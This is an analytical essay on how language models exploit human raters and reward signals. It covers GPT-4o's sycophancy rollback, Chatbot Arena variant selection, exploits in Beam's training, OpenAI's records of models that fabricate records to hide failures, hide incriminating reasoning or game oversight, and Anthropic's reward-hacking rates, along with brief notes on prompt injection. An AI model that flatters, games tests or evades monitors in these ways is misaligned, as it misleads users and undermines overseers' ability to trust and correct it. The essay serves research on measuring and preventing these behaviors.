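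By restoring an old model, OpenAI undid the training but did not test a repair. Its users presumably liked agreement as much afterwards as before. A test of one would keep the thumbs ratings in the reward, correct them for agreement, and train the model just as hard again.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. Delayed ratings worked for Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots because customers eventually learned what they had bought. A user whom a chatbot talks into a poor decision may never learn that it was poor, and so may stay satisfied.

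To see whether the repairs lasted, we would need to run the same sycophancy test on the withdrawn update, the version that replaced it and later models. OpenAI's two posts give no sycophancy rate for any model, so there is no baseline in them for later figures. Shapira and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that sycophancy can persist even in frontier systems. This suggests that the problem persisted in the industry, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's repairs worked.

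It would also be hard to say whether other faults had replaced sycophancy, because OpenAI uses that term for flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. If a later model stopped flattering people but still fueled their anger, one researcher might call that a failed repair and another a new exploit.

Public incidents are also a biased sample of exploits, because someone has to notice a fault before it can be reported. The only warning of GPT-4o's fault before the launch came from testers' informal impressions, and some exploits wouldn't create even that. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed every simple test that people thought to write, so a user would have been pleased with them and an expert in a hurry would have had nothing to report. Even if models kept finding new ways to mislead people, the incidents on record would mostly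 involve faults that were easy to notice, and many of those would be easy to reverse.

Sharma and colleagues collected the kind of data missing from OpenAI's account. They measured sycophancy throughout Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and also when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When the researchers chose the best of several answers instead, these repeated mistakes became less common. The starting models and prompts differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows that we can't assume selection and training will have the same effect. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so this stage wasn't its only source.

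### Choosing the best of many variants on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between two models without knowing which models they are. The site's operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model a single score. A high score brings publicity, so developers have a reason to pursue it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million votes covering 243 models. They report that developers could test several unreleased variants anonymously and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, or 43 from Meta if the leaderboard for models that process images is included. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

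A developer who does this is applying best-of-n sampling to whole models instead of answers, which is a weak form of optimization. By the best-of-n formula, choosing from 27 variants gives a KL divergence of about 2.3, compared with 10 for choosing from 60,000. This is useful for research because outsiders can sometimes count the variants, whereas they rarely know how long or how strongly a company trained a model. But the count leaves out the training that produced each variant, and it understates how effective the search is if the developer designs new variants after seeing the scores of earlier ones.

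The site's operators disagree with Singh and colleagues about how much this selection inflates a score, and replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Source of the figure | Variants | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' simulation, in their summary | 10 | About 100 points |
| Singh and colleagues' simulation, in their main text | 20 | About 50 points |
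| LMArena's analysis, with 3,000 votes | 50 | About 11 points |
| Two identical copies of a Cohere model | 2 | 17 points apart |
| Two different versions of a larger Cohere model | 2 | 38 points apart |

The two simulation figures can't both be right. The scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 for the best of 10 variants to beat the average by 100 points, but only about 27 for the best of 20 to beat it by 50. LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily, which seems fair because the spread determines the size of the simulated advantage.

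The real submissions are more informative. The identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95 percent intervals, two copies of the same model would differ by about 12 points on average by chance, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, yet four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. The 38-point gap between the different versions would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

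### What fresh votes can correct

LMArena says the inflation disappears as new votes come in. If a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 votes after its release.

New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck. Suppose the true appeal of a developer's variants to voters has a standard deviation of 15 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 11. The best of 27 variants will then score about 37 points above the average. About 13 of those points are luck, a regressional Goodhart effect that new votes would remove, and the other 24 would remain.

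LMArena says that substantial gains must come from real improvements to the model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if voters reliably prefer better answers. But if the winning variant won because it was wordier or more flattering, new voters would probably prefer it for the same reason, and the 24 points would remain however many people voted.

How often voters choose badly is disputed. Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback, rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. Random votes would produce about that much disagreement if every vote were a choice between two answers. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable. A single disagreement rate also can't show whether models are getting better at exploiting voters' mistakes.

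Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, taking 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from Arena. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
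|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

These results don't serve as a curve of rater approval against true quality, though they look a little like one. As LMArena points out, GPT-4o judged the ArenaHard answers, so no human rater was involved. MMLU measures something different from the quality of a chat answer, and the small decline in MMLU scores wasn't steady. Part of the improvement may also have come from familiarity with the prompts, which could help a model without it exploiting anyone's judgment. In the Arena traffic that Cohere received, 7.3 percent of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January.

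### Llama 4 and style control

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, according to the announcement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. This version ranked second. The downloadable Maverick model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

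The operators already had a way to correct for some of this. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) had introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting influence votes and adjusts the rankings. (LMSYS is the research group that started the site.) In simplified form, the model of a vote becomes

P(voter prefers A to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ × (style(A) − style(B)))

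Here, s is a model's score, style measures features such as length, and γ is the estimated effect of style on votes. If voters favor longer answers, γ captures that advantage and the scores reflect whatever else voters liked. The rankings changed when LMSYS applied this adjustment.

With style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. That is a surprisingly small drop if length and formatting were the main reasons it did so much better than the released version. Voters may have responded to something the adjustment didn't cover, such as emoticons or a warmer tone, or the experimental version may have given better answers. We can't tell which from the ranks alone, and The Decoder notes that score differences between models are often marginal, so a small change can move a model many places. The released model was also stronger than its rank suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama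 4 Maverick* places it 15th on a capabilities index, out of the 101 models tracked when it was released.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended style control to include emoji and the emotional tone of answers. The operators had corrected for length and formatting, a model with many emoticons did well, and they then had to correct for emoticons too. This sequence fits a fixed set of voter preferences that the operators were gradually adding to their model. It doesn't show adaptive exploitation, because Meta's variant hadn't been forced to replace a blocked exploit. Style control was only an option in April 2025, and the main ranking still rewarded long and heavily formatted answers, which Meta's variant gave along with the emoticons.

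Style control can't serve as a gold evaluation either. Some answers are longer because they are more complete, and the adjustment may wrongly lower their scores. The operators, who now call the site Arena, acknowledge a similar problem with emotional tone, since cheerful answers might also tend to be better. They have only observed which answers people preferred. An experiment that showed voters the same content in different styles could separate the effect of style from that of content.

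### The records that would make these usable tests

Neither episode includes a gold evaluation at several optimization strengths, but the companies may already have much of what researchers would need.

For GPT-4o, the most useful records would be saved checkpoints from the April training run and the models OpenAI built to test each change separately. OpenAI would also have to disclose how much weight it gave the thumbs ratings. Experts could then grade the models' answers to requests for personal advice and to questions in which the user states a false belief, without knowing which model wrote each answer. If OpenAI also reported how often users approved of each model, the results would show whether approval kept rising as quality fell. The experts should record every fault they find, not only sycophancy, so that researchers could draw a discovery curve. Repeating this with later models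 would show whether the repair lasted. OpenAI could publish the rates without releasing users' conversations.

For Arena, the 2,000 published contests would be a reasonable start. Experts could regrade both answers in each contest and count how often voters chose the experimental Maverick's answer when the other was better. At three minutes per answer, this would take about 200 hours. If the opposing answer were better in half the contests, and an equally large sample from the released Maverick were available, the study could detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in how often voters made this mistake. It would show whether the customized version was better at winning undeserved votes, but it would compare only two versions of the model.

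A full curve would require the scores and answers of all 27 private variants, including the ones Meta didn't publish. Researchers wouldn't need to train anything. They could rank the variants from lowest to highest by their Arena scores, have experts measure each one's quality, and calculate what would have happened if Meta had tested only k of them. The expected quality of the winner is

Q(k) = Σ g(i) × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(27, k)

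where g(i) is the expert rating of the variant ranked i-th from the bottom, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs over all 27 variants. With k = 1 this is the average quality of all the variants, and with k = 27 it is the quality of the one with the highest score. If Q(k) falls as k grows, stronger selection on votes was producing worse models.

At three minutes per answer, grading 400 answers from each variant would take about 540 hours and would measure each variant's share of good answers to within about 5 points. The right-hand end of the curve would be the least certain, because it depends on a single variant. If Meta designed its later variants using the earlier scores, choosing k of them at random would misrepresent how the search worked, so the records would need to include submission dates. Because the KL divergence is only 2.3 at the far end, a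 flat curve would be weak evidence about what happens when a company trains a model directly on users' votes, as OpenAI did.

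## What AI laboratories measure and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card for each major model that describes how they tested it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, sometimes publish technical reports that describe training in more detail. These companies save checkpoints and collect feedback on a scale no university can match, so their records could settle much of the dispute. But they report mostly on models that cheat on tests or break rules while using software, and much less on models that win people's approval for bad answers.

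A company's description of its own tests is also limited as evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, treats a system card as good evidence of the procedure a company says it followed, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than another.

### Human ratings of successive models

Some earlier reports described in some detail how people rated a model as its training progressed. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their models about once a week with new crowd-worker comparisons, and reported how crowd-workers ranked the resulting models. They also split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. As training progressed, the two reward models'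 scores for the policy's answers increasingly diverged.

Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) described five rounds of RLHF. Meta plotted progress from round to round using its own reward models and GPT-4 as judges, and had people check the major versions. Neither project had a gold evaluation to reveal faults that its raters all tended to miss.

The closest current equivalent to such a test is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new human ratings of answers from its latest checkpoints and from comparison models, using 200 to 300 prompts. Five people judged each pair of answers, rating overall preference and qualities such as correctness, focus and tone. The company calls these ratings its main defense against Goodhart effects, because only new ratings of the trained model's own answers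 can reliably show that the reward has stopped tracking what people want.

In the ratings of early checkpoints, people's overall preference depended most on whether an answer covered everything they had asked for, but as the model improved, it depended more on whether the answer stayed focused. A judge model calibrated only on the early ratings might have kept rewarding longer, more complete answers after people had begun to want shorter ones. A repair can therefore go out of date even if the policy learns no new exploit.

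Each round of ratings was too small to show gradual changes. By the sample-size formula used earlier for false positive rates, two rounds of 250 prompts could reliably distinguish win rates only if they differed by 12 or 13 percentage points. (Using the same prompts in both rounds would help somewhat.)

Reflection took the average of the three ratings that agreed most closely as the true label for each pair. This reduces noise, but it can also discard evidence of a real problem. Suppose each of the five raters has a 30 percent chance of noticing an invented quotation, and rates the answer low if they do. At least one rater will notice it 83 percent of the time, but three or more will notice it only 16 percent of the time. When only one or two notice it, the three closest ratings come from people who missed it. A laboratory that kept the discarded ratings could look for exploits among the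 answers that one or two raters scored much lower than the others did.

At the end of training, people preferred Beam's answers to those of GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, in 56.3 percent of comparisons. A judge model calibrated on the human ratings had predicted 56.5 percent. If the human comparison used about 250 prompts, its margin of error was about 6 points, so the close match was partly luck.

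### What changes when tests and judge models supply the reward

People rated only a tiny fraction of what Beam produced in training. Reinforcement learning generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, and rating them all at three minutes each would take about five million hours. Reflection trained one model mostly on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and another on qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. It then trained the final model to imitate both. The reward came from several automatic sources, and people had a different role in each.

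| Source of reward | What the policy could exploit | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests of a program | Gaps in the tests | None in scoring |
| Judge model that has the correct answer | How the judge interprets wording | None in scoring |
| Judge model that has a rubric | Missing or vague items | Can write the rubric |
| Judge model that compares two answers | The judge's own errors, and biases it learned from raters | Provide ratings for calibration |

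For the first two sources, gold evaluations are easy to obtain, and Reflection published results from many checkpoints. In one part of training, for example, the model answered short factual questions and received 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore scored higher on average than declining only when the guess had more than a 50 percent chance of being right. The company tracked wrong answers on held-out questions throughout training and ran a separate 600-question benchmark on every tenth checkpoint. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions whose answers the model already knew stayed about the same.

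This is the type of curve missing for human raters, but the reward here came from comparing each answer with a known correct one, so nobody had to be persuaded. For the part of training that did depend on human preferences, the published curve used a judge model calibrated on ratings from the same program. Gold evaluations are therefore most common in the kinds of training that rater errors affect least.

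The shift to automatic rewards should reduce some kinds of exploitation, since flattering someone doesn't help a policy pass an automatic test. But a judge model can still pass on biases it learned from raters, and the company may have records of the judge model's mistakes but no separate record of the human mistakes that caused them.

### Exploits found while training Beam

Reflection tried three versions of its training method for conversations. Scores from its calibrated judge model peaked early with the first version, then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second version used stronger judge models and better answers for comparison, but the scores leveled off early. The company then fixed further exploits, and the scores rose throughout training with the third version.

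This is some evidence that developers can fix the exploitable flaws in a reward model well enough to complete a useful training run. It's weaker evidence that exploitation is bounded, because scores might have fallen if the third run had continued. The judge model that provided the scores was also trained on the same pool of human ratings as the reward model, so it could have given high scores to an exploit that worked on the raters.

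In one exploit the report describes, the factual questions had a five-level reward that distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The judge model inferred confidence from wording, and the policy exploited this. Reflection switched to the three-level reward and told the judge to penalize multiple answers and empty ones. In another case, training on customer-service tasks, some of which required follow-up questions, made the model ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company added one grader to penalize unnecessary content and another to penalize withholding content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. Penalizing both makes sense because the retrained reward model in the counseling experiment became exploitable by one-word replies.

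For software tasks, Reflection used a judge model to review solutions that had passed their tests. A solution judged to be cheating earned no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during training as the policy began to cheat in new ways, and it removed some exploitable tasks. It kept different versions of the instructions, so their history might show roughly when the company noticed each exploit. Those dates could be used to plot a discovery curve for exploits of software tests, but Reflection's report gives neither the dates nor the number of exploits.

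Reflection also forecast which behaviors would spread during training. Its equation, in slightly simplified notation, is

dL/dt ≈ 2kg × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the behavior, L is the log-odds of π, ln(π/(1 − π)), and t is the number of training batches. The reward advantage, g, is how many standard deviations higher the behavior's reward is than the alternatives' reward, and k is a learning constant estimated from one completed run. Before training, the company measured π and g from a few dozen groups of answers.

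A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 training runs. Its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best of several attempts. The equation for behaviors predicted whether particular faults would become more or less common under different rewards. Reflection used such forecasts to design penalties for faults like unnecessary formatting.

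The equation also implies something about the timing of rare exploits. If a behavior starts in a small share of answers, π₀, and its reward advantage stays the same, it takes about

t ≈ 1 / (2kgπ₀)

batches to become common. An exploit in 0.1 percent of answers therefore takes ten times as long as one in 1 percent. Lyu and colleagues' data on flaws in judge models followed nearly the same inverse rule, so a laboratory could use these forecasts in the same way, treating an exploit that spreads much earlier than predicted as a possible sign of adaptation.

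That check would work only for behaviors common enough to measure in advance. If the company examined 36 groups of 16 answers, it would have a 56 percent chance of missing an exploit that appears in 0.1 percent of answers.

### OpenAI's records of misbehavior

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised better checks for sycophancy, but its newer publications focus more on AI agents that act without permission. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behavior as reinforcement learning progresses, and uses this to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

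OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehavior. The agents change a task, observe how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. When the search reveals a gap in the company's tests, staff confirm the finding and build a fixed test to compare models and possible repairs. Records of these searches could show how much compute it takes to find each new failure. The company says only that the agents receive considerable compute, and it plans to share more results later.

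In one type of failure, a model fabricated replacement records without telling the user, and a rater who saw only the finished records might well approve them. Other failures, such as using someone else's credentials or removing a validation check, mainly exploit software or weak permissions. A useful log would record whether each failure exploited a person or a system, since a single count would mix the two.

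Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the model's success rate at resisting them against the number of attempts an attacker can make. With a limit of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it resists all n.

A similar measure would work for raters. Before training, Wen and colleagues' reading model had a false positive rate of 46.7 percent in the general reward model condition. If three wrong answers each independently had that chance of fooling a rater, the rater would reject all three 15 percent of the time. At the trained model's rate of 70.2 percent, the rater would reject all three less than 3 percent of the time. Publishing such results for several checkpoints would show how training changes the effort needed to fool a rater.

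OpenAI reports that the share of indirect prompt injection attacks its model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. In these attacks, text in a document or web page is meant to redirect an AI agent. If every attack had an independent and equal chance of success, the average number of attacks needed for one success would have risen from about 27 to 476. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company retested jailbreaks found in earlier periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

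This is good evidence that repairs can make attacks harder when a company can generate and check the attacks automatically. It supports an analogy with bounded exploitation more than it supports a conclusion about raters, because a model can train on enormous numbers of attacks, while a rater warned about each one would probably forget most of them.

Exploits by newer models may also be harder to record. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but some of the decline could come from misbehavior that was harder to detect.

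OpenAI's closest measure of run-time adaptation concerns what it calls metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario the model has been given. The Astra card defines "oversight gaming" more narrowly, as acting on reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the evaluation was supposed to measure. This could include tailoring an answer to a rater's weakness, although the grader could also be a program or a judge model.

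OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Cotra's argument suggests the opposite bias, with models behaving better in tests they recognize. Awareness of a test can therefore bias the results in either direction, so a laboratory needs to compare them with the model's behavior elsewhere.

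RTTNews' *OpenAI Reports Six New Cases Of AI Models Showing Misaligned Behavior* (2026) describes six cases that OpenAI identified over six months of training and evaluation. In one, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were reportedly instructed during training to invent information to conceal failures from users. Because of those instructions, it is hard to count the case as an exploit the policy discovered itself. Six selected incidents also can't be used as a discovery curve.

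### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic (2026) includes reward hacking in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives both models' results on impossible tasks. A model can pass these tasks only by using an exploit.

| Impossible task | Instructions | Opus 4.6 hacking rate | Mythos Preview hacking rate |
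|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No instruction about hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less often than Opus 4.6 in all four comparisons. These are rates for two finished models, so they can't show whether the number of distinct exploits grew during training. Opus 4.6 hacked more often on computer tasks when told not to, but without the sample sizes it's hard to know whether this was chance.

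The design would also work with human raters. An experimenter could ask a model a question that a document doesn't answer, then count how often raters approve a response that claims it does. Every such approval would be undeserved, so the experimenter wouldn't need to hire experts to grade the responses.

Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, which used a Gemini model from Google DeepMind, checked answers against correct ones at several stages of training. This produced the right sort of quality curve, but the judge was a model instead of a person. People voted on Meta's private Chatbot Arena variants, but Meta hasn't published all of the variants' scores and answers. Neither the debate experiment nor the Llama 2 report shows how Google DeepMind or Meta trains its current products.

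### Comparing the practices

In this table, "stated" means that a company describes the practice without publishing the records. "Not found" applies only to the documents or experiments named in the row. The company may have unpublished records or describe them elsewhere. The Anthropic row is especially uncertain because it is based on the abstract of one system card and an outside summary of another, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

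| Laboratory and evidence | Expert or gold evaluation kept out of training | Several checkpoints | Distinct exploits dated | Search effort recorded | Search repeated after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, Beam conversations | Not found | Published with a judge model, stated for raters | Stated in part | Not found | Published for three training methods |
| Reflection, Beam tasks with checkable answers | Published | Published | Stated in part | Not found | Stated |
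| OpenAI, misbehavior and jailbreaks | Published | Stated | Stated in part | Published for jailbreaks, stated for misbehavior | Stated |
| Anthropic, impossible tasks | Published | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Google DeepMind, debate experiment | Published | Published | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Not found | Published with judge models | Not found | Not found | Not found |

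"Stated in part" covers records that could help someone build a dated list of exploits. Reflection says it changed its graders as new exploits appeared, and OpenAI says it counted flags at different training steps. Neither says it keeps a complete list of distinct exploits. A rising number of flags could come from one exploit becoming more common rather than from new exploits.

The gold evaluations in the table also measure different things. Reflection's factual questions measure correctness, Anthropic's impossible tasks measure cheating, and OpenAI's tests measure unsafe actions. No row has gold evaluations of answers that human raters approved at several stages of training. Reflection could probably create these most easily, since it already collects human ratings of successive checkpoints. Experts could regrade those answers without seeing the original ratings, and Reflection could publish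 how often raters had approved wrong answers.

### What outside evaluators could examine

Outsiders sometimes check a company's account of its own training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's analysis of a mistake in which judge models could read the chains of thought of models in training. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake with several models. The reviewer discussed the work with OpenAI staff and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Such a review can reveal a problem with the reward that would be hard to detect from the finished model, but the reviewer depends on the company for the evidence.

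Reflection also arranged for an outside company, Gray Swan, to test Beam for reward hacking before its release. Testing a finished model can reveal the exploits that remain, but not when they appeared or how many earlier ones the developer had removed. Access to training records can help a lot. In the auditing game, the teams with training data found the planted flaw, while the team limited to prompting did not.

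In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. To study rater exploitation, these evaluators would need saved checkpoints, individual human ratings, and the old versions of reward models and grading instructions. Working inside a company would not automatically give them access to these records. If they could see only a safety team's final report, they would have little more to work with than readers of a system card.

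Some of those records may already go to internal reviewers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. The post describes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An embedded evaluator could ask to see both the conclusion of such an argument and the checkpoint results behind it.

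OpenAI's training guidelines from September could make it easier to tell when an exploit began. They recommend storing transcripts of AI agents so that nobody can alter them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. If developers also stored ordinary answers this way, evaluators could search old answers for exploits that nobody noticed at the time. A random sample of 300 answers from each checkpoint would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of an exploit present in 1 percent of answers. Checking these samples would date an exploit more accurately than a log that begins when someone first reports it.

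Evaluators would need the original raters' ratings as well as the stored answers, because the answers alone would not show whether the raters approved of them. If users had provided those ratings, the company would have to protect the users' privacy, perhaps by letting evaluators work with the conversations on its own computers. To estimate the effort needed to find each exploit, evaluators would also need logs of failed searches, including the time or computing those searches took.
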